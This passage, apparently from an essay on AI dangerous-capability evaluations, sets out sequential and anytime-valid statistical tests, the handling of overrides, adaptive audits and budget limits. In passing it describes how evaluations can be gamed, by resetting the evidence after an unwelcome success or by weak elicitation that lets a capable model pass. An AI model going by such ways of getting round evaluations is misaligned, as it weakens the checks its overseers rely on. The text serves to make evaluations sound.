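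Overriding a verdict of "present" is more dangerous. Under the simple rule, a single success in 299 attempts prevents a verdict of "absent". If the evaluators dismiss that success as a fluke and clear the model anyway, they are in effect allowing one success, which raises the false-absence rate from 5% to 20% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Allowing one success while keeping that rate at 5% requires planning 473 attempts from the start.

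The developer may press for this kind of override, since a finding of danger can delay a release. Sometimes it will be right, because the scoring software might have counted a success that never happened, or the model might have found the answer in a file left there by mistake. In the Nigerian polio study, laboratories are assumed to follow up every positive result until they have confirmed it. Evaluators should do the same with successes, using criteria they wrote down beforehand.

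ICH's draft guideline recommends stating in the protocol when a trial's statistics require strict adherence to a rule, and outlining in the plan what could justify deviations if they are allowed. An evaluation's plan should make a result of "present" binding unless the test itself has a fault listed in the plan.

Wald's test can tolerate overrides if the evaluators lower its "absent" boundary slightly. The boundary of 0.011 is valid only if they stop whenever Λ reaches 9.9, because stopping there removes a few capable models that would otherwise have drifted back down to "absent". With a boundary of 0.01, false absences stay at or below 1% even if the evaluators ignore "present" and continue testing. Reaching that boundary takes 509 clean attempts, 11 more than before. A drug company faces the same trade-off in reverse when it decides whether to reclaim the Type I error from a binding futility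 rule.

The calculation must include all of the evidence, because evaluators who reset Λ to 1 after an unwelcome success would be repeating the test until the model passed.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

The boundary of 0.01 comes from anytime-valid inference, a family of methods that keep their error rate no matter how often someone checks the results or when they decide to stop. One way to see why these methods work is to imagine betting against the claim that the model succeeds at least 1% of the time.

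The evaluators start with £1 and stake it on each attempt. A clean attempt increases their money by about 0.9%, and a success costs them 90% of it. If the model's success rate is 1%, the bets are exactly fair, and if the rate is higher, they lose money on average. Either way, the chance that £1 ever grows to £100 is at most 1%. The evaluators can therefore declare absence when they reach £100, which takes 509 clean attempts, and the false-absence rate will not exceed 1%, whenever and however often they check the results.

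The bets require only that a dangerous model have at least a 1% chance of success on every attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones. The attempts do not have to be independent or use the same method. The condition fails if the method cannot draw out the capability at all. For example, a capable model given too few tokens to finish the task will fail every time, and the evaluators' £1 will grow to £100 as it would with a harmless model.

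Barnett and Thiergart's objection that a better method might still succeed applies to every boundary in this section. Statistical methods cannot rule this out, so the evaluators can only make claims about the setup they tested, such as that the success rate is below 1% with this scaffold and this budget.

Holmes and Walker (2026) write in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* that existing anytime-valid methods, which allow stopping at any time, often need nearly twice the data to match the power of an ordinary test. In one of their simulations, an ordinary test detected an effect 90% of the time, while a standard anytime-valid test detected it 44% of the time with about the same amount of data.

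Their alternative is a form of conditional power. At any point, researchers calculate the chance that the finished test will reject the null hypothesis, assuming the null hypothesis is true for all the remaining data. They stop once that chance passes a limit such as 95%. The method needs at most about 2% more data to match an ordinary test, and it uses around 20% less on average when the null hypothesis is false.

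Evaluators looking for rare successes would gain much less. Under the reversed null hypothesis, they calculate the chance that a model with no successes so far will finish all 299 attempts without one, assuming a 1% success rate on the remaining attempts. That chance does not reach 95% until only five attempts remain, so the evaluators could stop after 294. The method saves many attempts when early data can nearly settle the final result, but here a single success near the end can change the result, even after a long run without any.

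The limits are stricter still when evaluators change their approach as they learn. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who search for a failure mode, a type of input on which an AI system performs badly. The auditor chooses each test in light of earlier results. Zhou and colleagues run two tests side by side:

- One starts from the assumption that the system has no failure modes. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
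- The other starts from the assumption that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The auditor can stop as soon as the evidence against either assumption is strong enough. With a 5% error rate, that means a twentyfold return on the bets. If neither assumption is rejected, the audit is inconclusive.

The test for failing a system can end much earlier than the test for passing it. An auditor who already knew where a simulated system was weak could prove the weakness with as few as 15 to 25 observations. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully pass a system before the auditor has used the whole budget. With a 5% error rate, even a sound system would pass early at most 5% of the time. However many attempts have failed, an auditor who adapts could still find a weakness on the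 last planned one.

In the simulated network evaluation, a dangerous capability plays the role of the failure mode. The evaluators planned five weeks of work, ending with fine-tuning, and someone proposes stopping after three. Without an assumption about how fine-tuning would go, no statistical boundary can make the first three weeks' results evidence that it would fail. The evaluators can stop early if they find the capability, but to declare it absent under the original plan, they have to complete all five weeks.

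A weak audit can also pass a bad system. In the simulations, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems with a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues consider those verdicts mathematically correct, since each system did pass that audit, but warn that readers may take them as proof of robustness. Auditors who adapted their search took longer to pass a sound system because they were better at finding places where it might fail. If a search strategy would eventually find any failure mode, passing the audit becomes evidence about the whole system as the budget grows.

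### What to conclude when the budget runs out

Most evaluations have a deadline, so some will end before the test reaches either boundary. Shim notes that a sequential test loses power if researchers accept the null hypothesis whenever they run out of money. The null hypothesis is usually that the capability is absent, so a test with less power misses dangerous capabilities more often.

If the money runs out after 400 attempts, the reversed version of Wald's test cannot have reached "absent", which takes at least 498 attempts. A model with a 1% success rate will still be undecided about 18% of the time. If the evaluators treat "undecided" as "absent", the false-absence rate is about 18% instead of the planned 1%. Reporting "not ruled out" instead would keep that rate at zero.

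"Not ruled out" should therefore be the default. It is a weaker claim than "present", and the report should accompany it with the upper limit on the success rate that the evidence supports. Wildlife scientists use a similar verdict. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* begins with the hypothesis that infection is at or above a chosen level, and treats a sample too small to distinguish that hypothesis from its alternative as insufficient evidence of freedom from infection.

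The default matters most for models close to the danger threshold. The AI Security Institute has a template for arguing that a system lacks the capabilities to be unacceptably unsafe. The institute considers this argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. An undecided result is more worrying from a model that completed most steps of an attack than from one that never found the first weak password, even if neither finished the attack.

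People concerned about false alarms have a serious objection to this default. With a budget of 400 attempts, the evaluators could not clear any model, however harmless. Nearly all incapable models would end up as "not ruled out", and their developers would have to add safeguards or pay for more testing. A large company can easily afford another 100 attempts, but a university group that wants to publish a small model may not be able to.

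Evaluators can prevent much of this by checking, before they start, that the budget is large enough to reach a verdict of "absent". If it isn't, they should raise more money, choose a better elicitation method or make a weaker claim. Demanding 509 clean attempts would be hard to defend for a small model with a low prior probability of danger.

Keeping the model restricted until the evaluation is finished also removes the developer's incentive to stop too early. The developer would still gain from weak elicitation, so attempts that don't show the capability should count as evidence of its absence only if the same procedure has found the capability in positive controls.
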